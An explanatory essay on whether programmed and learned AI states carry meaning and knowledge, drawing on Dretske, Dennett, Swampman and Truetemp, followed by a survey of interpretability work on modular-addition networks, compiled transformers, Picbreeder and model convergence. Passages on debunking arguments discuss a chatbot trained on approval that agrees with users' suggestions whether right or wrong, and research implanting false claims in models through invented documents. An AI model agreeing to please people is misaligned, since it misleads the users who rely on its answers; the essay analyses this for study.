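In the 1980s, the philosopher Fred Dretske developed a theory that favours the second robot. It starts from the idea that one thing indicates another if, under normal conditions, the first never occurs without the second. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, expresses this as a probability of exactly one. If only people ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ringing bell indicates that a person is at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats Dretske's example of how this could change. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, a ringing bell no longer indicates that a person is at the door.

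A representation can be wrong, even though indication cannot. To explain this, Dretske proposed that a representation has the function of indicating something and can fail to do so, as a diseased heart can fail to pump. An engineer can give a state such a function, but its meaning then depends on what the engineer wanted. Dretske thought learning could give a state a function that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

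Consider a rat in a box where pressing a bar brings food only while a light is on. The rat has an inner state that registers the light, and at first this state has no effect on its paws. Because pressing pays off only when the state is active, training connects the two. On Dretske's definition, where C is an internal state and F is a condition in the world,

C represents F if and only if C came to cause some movement because C indicated F

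He also distinguished two kinds of cause. When a room cools below 68°F (20°C), the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater. But it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how somebody wired it. In the rat, the "wiring" exists because of what the state indicated, so what the state is about helps to explain what the rat does. In that sense the state means something to the rat, whereas the thermostat's state gets its meaning from the person who wired it.

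The first robot is like the thermostat and the second is like the rat. The third is harder to classify, because its wiring has the same form as the second's but it has learned nothing itself. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, quotes a letter in which Dretske allows that a machine could acquire meaning of its own, but not have it at the moment of its creation. On this view, the third robot would apparently have to guide some visitors before it could have meaning of its own.

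Dretske also required learning because he thought it could settle what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The bacteria have made a mistake if the function of their internal magnets is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature escapes this ambiguity if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because no fixed list of nearby signals then covers everything its state responds to. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so there is a fixed list after all. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

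Ludwig doubts that learned content explains behaviour either. He argues that the second robot's bridge state already controls the route by the time it has its function, so having the function cannot explain how it gained control. It gained control because it used to occur along with closures. He also argues that if someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain what they did by citing their reasons, though they would have almost no learning history. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, makes a related objection to an earlier paper of Dretske's, that the mere fact that a symbol has a meaning causes nothing, in people or in machines. If these critics are right, Dretske has identified a real difference in how the first two robots came to work, but not in what makes them turn at the bridge today.

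### The coin machine that went to Panama

Dennett argues against the distinction between borrowed and original meaning. His example is an American drinks machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. We can read Q as "US quarter here now". When a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts the machine into Q, we call that a mistake, but only because the machine's makers and owners want quarters.

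Suppose someone then ships the machine to Panama. American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas between 1966 and 1984 from the same metal stock as US quarters, and a standard vending machine cannot tell the two apart. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the state it enters when it accepts a coin now means "quarter-balboa here now", even though nothing inside the machine has changed, and a US quarter triggers that state by mistake. If the machine arrived by accident, Dennett thinks its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody notices that it can detect the coins and starts using it for that.

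Many philosophers accept all this for vending machines but deny that it applies to people. Dennett answers by imagining someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect their hibernation capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and bargain with rival robots. Anyone who holds that artefacts have only borrowed meaning must say the same of this robot, however clever it is. But evolution built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving genes. By that standard, human thoughts also have only borrowed meaning, derived from a process that does not think.

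Dennett argues that if trial and error within one life can give a state its function, so can trial and error over generations. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. Dretske was willing to say that it has no beliefs about this, since he thought there were no innate beliefs. Dennett also discusses Jerry Fodor's objection that, on Dretske's early account, a state can be mistaken only after the learning period is over, and nothing marks where that period ends. For a robot that keeps learning while it works, the learning period never ends.

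This is a strong case for treating evolution and learning alike, but a weaker one for including programming. The first robot's rule exists because a person already had a thought about the bridge, whereas neither the rat's training nor the cuckoo's ancestry required anyone to think about lights or eggs. Dennett grants that evolution has no foresight, but he doesn't think this gives its products a superior kind of meaning. He also says that when two readings of a state's function fit equally well, no further fact decides between them. He applies this to people's thoughts as much as to coin machines, which many people find hard to accept about their own minds.

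### Can training on text make a state about the world?

Language models revived the dispute because most of their training involves only text. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad criticized the AI systems of his day, whose symbols people had defined by other symbols. He used the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words and never to a horse or a bridge. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a language model can overcome this problem and connect its symbols to things in the world.

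On one account, a state must meet two conditions to represent something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and it must have a selection history, meaning that a past process kept it because it carried that information. A language model's states can easily meet the first condition, because the model learned from texts written by people who deal with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what they learned from teachers and books.

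For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. If the people whose preferences guide it always choose the more accurate answer, the internal states that survive do so because they help the model say true things. Their function is now to track the world, and when they fail, the model misrepresents it. The model need not be accurate very often. It can hallucinate and still have states about bridges, just as a broken thermometer still has the function of measuring temperature.

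Their second, more tentative argument is that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can predict more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main evidence is a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square's encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to be enough only in limited areas with rigid rules. Even there the evidence is mixed, since Vafa and colleagues found that their own Othello networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same moves.

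On this account, giving a model a camera or a body does not help by itself. SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break instructions into steps, but nobody adjusts the model according to whether the steps succeed, so its states gain no new function. More recent robot models learn from combinations of images, instructions and movements. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that some of these models' states persist because they help the robot achieve a particular result.

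Critics have raised several objections to the fine-tuning argument. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure should determine whether the models have meaning, when pretraining accounts for most of what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, and that simple animals have meaningful states. Their reply seems right, and fine-tuning has also become much less minor since 2023.

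*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that fine-tuning only trains a model to predict more sequences of tokens. This describes fine-tuning on example answers fairly well, but it describes training by reward less well, because the model writes its own answer and the score depends on something else, such as whether a program runs.

Another difficulty is that training may not count as selection. *Learning and Selection* argues that many learning processes are not selection processes, which is a problem for any theory that derives meaning from selection. Pretraining seems to be a learning process of this kind, because gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight rather than trying several variants and keeping the best. Training by reward comes closer, since the model often tries several answers to the same question and the successful ones become more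 common. Some philosophers would loosen the definition of selection to include any process that strengthens some connections and lets others fade, which both kinds of training do. But they need an independent reason for the looser definition, or they will seem to have chosen it to get the answer they wanted.

### The bridge, or what people believe about the bridge

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that representation requires a selection history but draws a different conclusion. It argues that pretraining selects states for predicting words, so those states represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

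The two positions differ when the raters are wrong. Suppose the council reopened a bridge this morning, but the people rating a chatbot's answers haven't heard and reward it for saying that the bridge is closed. The chatbot's internal state is in error if its function is to track the bridge, but is working as it should if its function is to track what people believe. The magnetic bacteria raise the same puzzle, with the magnetic field in the role of the raters' beliefs.

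Biologists and philosophers often settle such questions by asking which property caused the result. Evolution selected hearts for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals survive. This test does not clearly support the conference paper, even though a rating depends directly on what the rater believes and only indirectly on the bridge. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and evolution favoured the habit because such things were usually food, although the frog's eyes never respond to nutritional value. If the nearest cause always fixed the content, the frog could represent only moving specks, and people only patterns of light.

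The frog and the chatbot still differ. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, points out that theories of this kind became credible through their application to animals selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, whereas a language model gets its link with the world from human raters. A frog that keeps snapping at lead pellets will starve whatever anyone believes about pellets, but a chatbot loses nothing by sharing its raters' mistake.

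The objection therefore applies to states learned from a particular kind of reward, not to learned states in general. It doesn't apply to the second robot, whose visitors fail to arrive if its bridge state is wrong. It applies only weakly to a model that is rewarded when a program runs or a proof passes a checker, at least for the model's states about programs and proofs. A typical chatbot has been through several kinds of training, so the objection may apply more to some of its states than to others.

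### Meaning from use

The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes to explain AI systems' functions without appealing to their training history. AI systems are artefacts, so their functions can come from the people who design, deploy or use them. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its "deployment function", even if training rewarded it only for predicting words.

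The paper argues that engineers' intentions can give functions to the parts of a neural network, even though the engineers don't know what most of those parts do. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted durable harbours, and resisting cracks was the plates' function because it made the harbours durable. Similarly, the function of a part of a network is whatever it does to help the system do its job. The part misrepresents when it should carry some piece of information and fails to.

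The paper prefers this account mainly on practical grounds, because researchers who examine a network usually want to know how its parts contribute to the tasks people now use it for, not what training once rewarded. The account also handles Dennett's coin machine easily, since it implies that the machine's internal state changes meaning when the machine is given a new job.

The theory does less well with states that serve no purpose anyone gave the system. Flint worried that a robot vacuum cleaner might develop a sophisticated understanding of its owners. If that understanding contributes nothing to cleaning, it has no deployment function, and the theory gives no reason to say that it represents people. An account based on selection history could say that it does, provided that training had strengthened it for some reason. Dretske would add that every meaning in the new theory is borrowed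 from the people who give the system its purpose.

The table applies each view to the bridge state and to one more version of the example, in which a chatbot learned about closures from text and from people who rated its accuracy. None of these authors discusses the example, so the entries are extensions of their views.

| View | Written by a programmer | Learned by guiding visitors | Learned from text and ratings | Copied from the robot that learned |
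|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Borrowed meaning | Meaning of its own | Doubtful, because texts and raters are sometimes wrong | Borrowed until the copy learns for itself |
| Dennett | About the bridge, because that is its job | The same | The same | The same, if someone chose the copy for the job |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | About the bridge, if a designer's choice counts as selection | About the bridge | About the bridge | About the bridge, by inheritance |
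| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Not covered | Not covered | About people's beliefs | Not covered |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | About the bridge while people use it for directions | The same | The same | The same |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a larger system inherits whatever meaning its built-in language model already had. They do not discuss deliberate copies, but copied weights seem to be a similar case. Only Dretske's view clearly separates the programmed robot from the one that learned.

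### A thermometer in the head

Even if all these states are about the bridge and all of them are right, they might not amount to knowledge. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in his head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp thinks that it is 104°F (40°C), and it is. He has no idea where the thought came from and has never checked such thoughts against a thermometer. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know the temperature.

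A simple reliabilist has to disagree with Lehrer and say that Truetemp knows the temperature, since the device is nearly always right. More careful reliabilists also require that the belief would survive any other reliable thinking the person could have done. Truetemp could have reflected that people can't normally sense the exact temperature, and that might have made him drop the belief. This condition lets reliabilists agree with Lehrer, but it makes knowledge depend partly on what Truetemp could find out by reflecting, which is close to what internalists wanted.

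Internalists agree with Lehrer because Truetemp has no accessible reason for his belief. A reliabilist can reply that small children and animals can't give reasons for trusting their eyes either, yet most of us say that a dog knows where its bowl is. The intuition behind the example is also unstable. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg reported that students were more willing to say that Truetemp knows after reading about someone who clearly didn't know something, and less willing after reading about a clear case of knowledge.

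A third group of theories is based on what a faculty is for. Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that a belief can be knowledge only if it comes from faculties that work properly according to a design aimed at truth, whether the designer was evolution or God. Truetemp's surgeon built the device to produce true thoughts, so it might qualify, whereas a brain tumour that happened to have the same effect would not. It seems strange that this difference should matter so much when Truetemp could never detect it and the thoughts are equally accurate. Plantinga's supporters can answer that the tumour would produce accurate thoughts only by luck, and that knowledge requires more than true belief in order to rule out luck.

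Lehrer's case is about a man, and extending it to machines does not count against direct programming as such. The first robot can report that it turned back because the sensor on the barrier was blocked, and Cyc can list the steps and sources behind its answers. Both can give reasons, which Truetemp cannot, because people programmed them to. The closer match to Truetemp is a network whose weights someone has edited directly so that it simply gives the right answer. A network that learned the answer from thousands of texts is often in much the same position, since it can't look up which texts they were.

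Slocum and colleagues implanted claims in models by training them on invented documents, and the models could defend those claims at length. If one of the claims had happened to be true, the model could have given reasons for a true belief, but those reasons would have been false. This resembles Gettier's examples more than Lehrer's, and even an internalist who accepted the model's reasons in good faith would have to say that its belief was true by luck.

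### The accidental duplicate

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranging its molecules into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. If meaning requires a history of evolution or learning, Swampman's brain states mean nothing, and he has no beliefs that could be knowledge. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* mentions an informal survey in which this consequence was the main thing that put the author's colleagues off theories that base meaning on selection.

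Defenders of these theories respond in two ways. Some try to weaken the intuition. Dretske imagined a junkyard storm that assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" never moves. The gauge isn't failing to do anything, because nothing designed it to measure fuel, even though we may be tempted to call it broken. Others say that intuitions about impossible cases are irrelevant. People in 1700 might have called any clear, drinkable liquid water, but that doesn't show that water could be something other than H₂O. Similarly, a theory of what meaning is might show that our first impressions about it are wrong.

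Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the case to language models. Suppose an untrained model's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. If the model has 8 billion weights of 16 random bits each, the chance of this is 1 in 2^128,000,000,000. They say that the untrained model's states would mean nothing, though even brief fine-tuning would begin to give them functions. In their second case, a model that has only been pretrained happens to have the same weights as one that has also been fine-tuned. Its states keep whatever meaning pretraining gave them, but lack the meaning that fine-tuning gave the other model's states.

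The case of Swampman, the duplicate of Davidson created by lightning, looks different when the question is knowledge rather than meaning. Suppose Swampman does have beliefs, including the belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria. A reliabilist will deny that he knows this, because the belief was produced by lightning, which doesn't reliably produce true beliefs. The beliefs he forms by looking around the swamp can count as knowledge, since his eyes work as well as Davidson's. An internalist who looks only at his present mental life will find him as justified as Davidson about Vienna, but most internalists would still deny that he knows it, because the belief is true only by luck. Reliabilists and most internalists therefore agree about the stored facts he began with, though a defender of Swampman could point out that he will be able to confirm most of what he believes within a few days.

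This verdict doesn't apply to brain emulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson and that the resemblance is a complete coincidence. An emulation of the town's head gardener, by contrast, would believe the garden is behind the library because the gardener believed it, and the gardener believed it because the garden was there. If the garden had been somewhere else, the emulation would have said so. Copying here passes on knowledge without producing it, as memory and testimony do. If 95% of the gardener's beliefs about places are true, and copying preserves 98% of them and turns the rest into errors, about 93% of the emulation's will be true. A reliabilist could accept that level of reliability, and a theory that bases function on selection can allow the copy to inherit functions, much as a newborn's heart gets its function from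 its ancestors' hearts.

However good the copying, some of the gardener's beliefs would be false in the emulation unless it really is the gardener. Everyone agrees that Swampman would be wrong to think he is going home to his wife, because the house and the wife are Davidson's. In the same way, an emulation that isn't the gardener would be wrong to think it planted the roses, but it could still be right about where they are.

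### Beliefs selected for something other than truth

Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that their belief came from such a pill, and who has no other evidence, should stop being confident, even though the belief is true. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. On this reasoning, a belief is unjustified if the process that explains why someone holds it would have produced it whether or not it was true. Joyce used the argument against moral beliefs, which evolution may have favoured because they helped people cooperate.

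The argument can be extended to a chatbot trained on approval, though that takes it well beyond Joyce's target. Suppose a visitor says that the garden must be behind the library, and the chatbot agrees. If it agrees with 90% of such suggestions whether they are right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence, and a visitor who was 50% sure should remain 50% sure. Now suppose that its training instead rewarded it when visitors reached their destination, and that it agrees with 90% of correct suggestions but only 20% of wrong ones. The visitor's confidence should then rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. The debunking argument works only to the extent that the chatbot agrees with correct and wrong suggestions at similar rates.

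It can also apply to the other routes. If a programmer wrote "the best café is next to the garden" because the café paid for it, the entry would be there even if the coffee were bad. An emulation of the gardener would inherit any belief the gardener had formed through wishful thinking.

For a reliabilist, the chatbot's belief was never justified, because pleasing people is a poor way to arrive at the truth. The best reply is that the belief may have come from a different process. Yang and colleagues found that reward mostly makes stored facts easier to reach, so the chatbot may have learned the fact in pretraining, and approval may have affected only when the chatbot states it. Shapira and colleagues also found that reward models don't always favour agreement. A debunker has to show that the chatbot holds this particular belief because of approval.

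An internalist would say that the chatbot loses its justification only when it has evidence of how its training worked. A model trained on texts about sycophancy may already have such evidence. But internalism also implies that a system whose developers withheld this evidence would be better justified than an informed one, which is a difficulty for the view because both would be wrong equally often.

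A theory based on selection raises a more radical possibility, illustrated by imaginary creatures called the kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy the colour red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. Ruth Millikan, who bases meaning on what made a state beneficial, accepts that the kimu's inner state represents something like "fewer snorf this way" rather than red. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's state that spread because visitors approved might mean "this will please them". Its answer would then express no belief about the garden that could be justified or unjustified. Other theorists base meaning on what a state responds to, which is red for the kimu and could be the garden for the chatbot.

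Perhaps the strongest objection to debunking arguments is that they may undermine everyone's beliefs. Evolution selected human senses for survival and reproduction, which can favour error. If a fish loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing and the equivalent of 1,000 by being eaten, it does well to flee from shapes even when 99% of them turn out not to be predators. Plantinga argued that people who believe evolution alone produced their minds therefore have no reason to trust them. The usual reply is that a creature can't keep avoiding predators, finding food or crossing rivers without being right about many features of each. One can defend a reward-trained system in the same way, but only on matters where mistakes lowered its score.

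A belief with a bad origin can later gain a better basis. If the chatbot first agreed with the visitor to be pleasing, but then checks the council's map and finds the garden behind the library, it holds the same belief on a new basis. Anyone trying to debunk the belief would then have to challenge the evidence from the map.

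## What can be read inside programmed and learned systems

The council's map can support a chatbot's belief about the garden only if the chatbot relies on the map. An inspector can't tell this from the chatbot's answer alone and would have to look inside the chatbot. What the inspector finds there depends heavily on whether people wrote the information in or the system learned it.

### Reading rules

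A doctor can read one of MYCIN's rules and judge it without reading the others. The same is true of a clerk's table entry, "garden: behind the library".

Understanding a large rule base as a whole is much harder, and its behavior can surprise even the people who wrote it, although they can inspect every rule. MYCIN's 500 or so rules make about 125,000 pairs, and any pair might interact. In Heckerman's example of the burglar alarm and the earthquake, two rules that each look sensible produce an error together. Cyc has about 30 million entries. Someone who read one every second for eight hours a day would need nearly three years to finish, and would still have to work out which entries affect each other.

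### A network that adds by turning

In a neural network there are no sentences to read, only weights and activations. Researchers have to work out what it computes, and the best-known example is a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3. A programmer would write this in one line:

(a + b) % 12

The % sign gives the remainder after division. 15 divided by 12 leaves 3.

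In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers as on a clock, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. They showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs with the right answers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

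The network had learned to turn numbers into rotations. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. Together they make 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, and 90° is 3. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores each number's position on the circle as a cosine and a sine, and its later layers combine them with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

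sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 240° and 210°, the first formula gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point it has calculated. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the right answer would lead by only 0.0015. The network therefore does the calculation on several circles at once, each turning by a different angle per step, and adds up the scores. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle might turn 150° for each hour.

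| Possible answer to 8 + 7 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network relied on five speeds.

The explanation passed several tests. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five speeds reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. The removal results matter most because they show that the network depends on the rotations, not just that rotations can be found in it.

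The team could also watch the method develop. The rotations grew steadily stronger while the network was still getting unseen pairs wrong. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped only later, as training removed what it had memorised. Tests of its answers alone would have shown no sign of the new method for thousands of steps.

Anyone who knows what % means can check the one-line program and switch it to a 24-hour clock by changing one number. Explaining the network took a research project, and changing 113 to another number would require retraining it.

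### How many ways to add?

Another network trained on the same task may work differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method described above the "Clock". They found a second method, the "Pizza", in networks whose attention they had fixed to treat all tokens alike.

The Pizza method averages the two points on the circle to get a point inside it. For 8 and 7, the midpoint is at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, or 90°, which is again 3. The doubling matters because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45°, directly opposite 225°, and doubling 45° also gives 90°.

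Unlike the Clock, this method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network was 33% accurate using one circle alone and 91% accurate using three together. They found that the strength of attention and the width of the network affected which method it learned. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

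Later work has weakened the claim that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks by looking at whole groups of neurons. The filled disc that the Pizza method produces also appeared in networks that supposedly used the Clock, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock's version of this step is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, formed a doughnut shape instead, which gives the disc when flattened.

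*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one general method behind both kinds of network. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by other numbers. For example, only 3, 7 and 11 among the numbers below 12 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and of these only 3 is divisible by 3. Each speed of rotation in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, but less precisely than a remainder does.

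Repeated training can therefore give different speeds and shapes, and sometimes layouts that nobody has explained. Whether the algorithms count as different depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm includes. The newer results also cover only modular addition, and the mathematical proof makes assumptions about how the network arranges its numbers.

Even this tiny network has taken years to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked the output of the layer that doubles the angle for every input, but had not explained how the layer worked.

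A network can also look unreadable because researchers are using the wrong tool. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock seemed to use every possible speed of rotation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the networks turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven numbers, for instance, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. When researchers used a mathematical transform suited to multiplication, the rotations became as clear as those in networks that learned addition.

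### Programs turned into weights

Researchers trying to explain how a trained network works usually have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. One remedy is to write a program first and then turn it into a network. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, makes transformers from programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do.

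Suppose a program computes, at each point in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiler sets the weights of one layer so that it marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. It sets an attention head to attend equally to every letter up to and including the current one and average their marks. For "x a c x", the network outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Although the result consists of weights, this is direct programming because no training takes place.

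Researchers can then run an interpretability tool on the network and see whether it finds the layer that marks each "x" and the head that takes the average. If the tool also picks out parts that do nothing, they can count that as an error.

Compiled networks are an easy test, though. The compiler keeps each quantity separate, while training often mixes several together in the same neurons, so a tool could do well on a compiled network and fail on a trained one. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of test networks, reduces this problem because its networks are trained to follow known programs, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary trained networks. Such tests still cover only programs that people can write, so they can't show whether a tool would recognise a method nobody has thought of.

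### One skull, two sets of insides

Gradient descent eventually found a compact method for modular addition, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where it failed to find one. The paper compares networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull but arrived at it in different ways.

Each network takes the position of one pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. This makes the network unusually easy to inspect, because a researcher can also draw any neuron's activity across all the pixels as a picture and see how the skull takes shape layer by layer.

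The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They picked the ones they liked from 15 images at a time, and the program made new versions by randomly changing the weights and wiring of the networks that generated the chosen images. Nobody set out to breed a skull. Left-right symmetry appeared early in its ancestry, long before anything that looked like a face, and later versions built on it.

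Kumar and colleagues converted this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the colour of all 65,536 pixels in the first network's picture, which produced a picture that looks identical.

In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons show recognisable features of the skull, such as the eyes or mouth. The whole network contains only 24 different patterns. The trained network contains far more, many of them irregular patches that look nothing like a skull, and its patterns aren't symmetrical until the final layer.

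The team also varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made one eye wink, and most changes kept the skull symmetrical. In the trained network, changes distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. Networks that drew an apple and a butterfly gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung only the stem, while in the trained one, changing a weight altered the colour of both the stem and the background.

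Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single rule, such as symmetry, and entangled because features that could be independent affect each other.

Looking at single neurons could have hidden order in the trained network, as it did in the multiplication networks, but regrouping the neurons' activity statistically made the patterns only slightly tidier. Changing many weights together in random directions gave the same contrast, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how one groups the neurons. Networks built from a more standard kind of neuron were just as disorderly.

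The comparison still depends largely on how the pictures look. The team chose which weight changes to print, trying to show both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set online. They did not test whether the evolved network would learn a new face faster, as their argument implies it would.

Training on a single picture also does little to steer gradient descent towards a general rule. Training covered every pixel, so the network never had to fill in a part it hadn't seen. Nanda and colleagues' network did have to handle unseen pairs, and it learned to do so only when training kept pushing its weights towards zero. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with trillions of skulls instead of one. Picbreeder's visitors may also have favoured symmetry because people tend to find it attractive, and the program included neurons that easily produce symmetrical patterns.

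Gradient descent may not be the main cause. In a 2011 experiment, researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary method with existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the originals. Picbreeder resembles training by reward, with people's approval as the score, but people could change their minds about what they wanted. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this freedom matters most, because it lets a search keep a regularity such as symmetry before anyone knows what it will be useful for.

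Their evidence about large language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests its method for adding depended on what it was adding. GPT-4 made no such mistake, but, as with the skull, correct answers cannot show whether a model now has one method for adding or just more of them.

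### Do large models become more alike?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If the hypothesis is right, learning to interpret one model would make it easier to interpret the next.

The main evidence that vision and language models represent things similarly comes from captioned pictures. Suppose there are 1,024 picture-caption pairs. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for its caption with a language model, then count how many pairs appear in both sets of ten. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%. More capable language models tend to overlap more with vision models.

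Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that chance can inflate some of these measures. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which can raise the similarity score even between unrelated networks. They also have more layers, which gives researchers more chances to find a high score if they report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 such pairs.

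To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how high the mismatched pairs scored. If real pairs score 0.40 and shuffled pairs rarely score above 0.35, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of vision and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and a measure that compares all the similarities between items at once fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between the language model's ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models increasingly match in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

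Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this goes too far. They show that correcting the best match across all layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers in the middle or at the end of the models, the broader similarity kept its original trend with model size. It is therefore still an open question whether models converge on more than neighbours.

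They also question some of the evidence against the hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that the overlap of neighbours collapses in larger collections of pictures. But ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, while ten out of a million are 0.001%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

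However, similarity between models need not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. Trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

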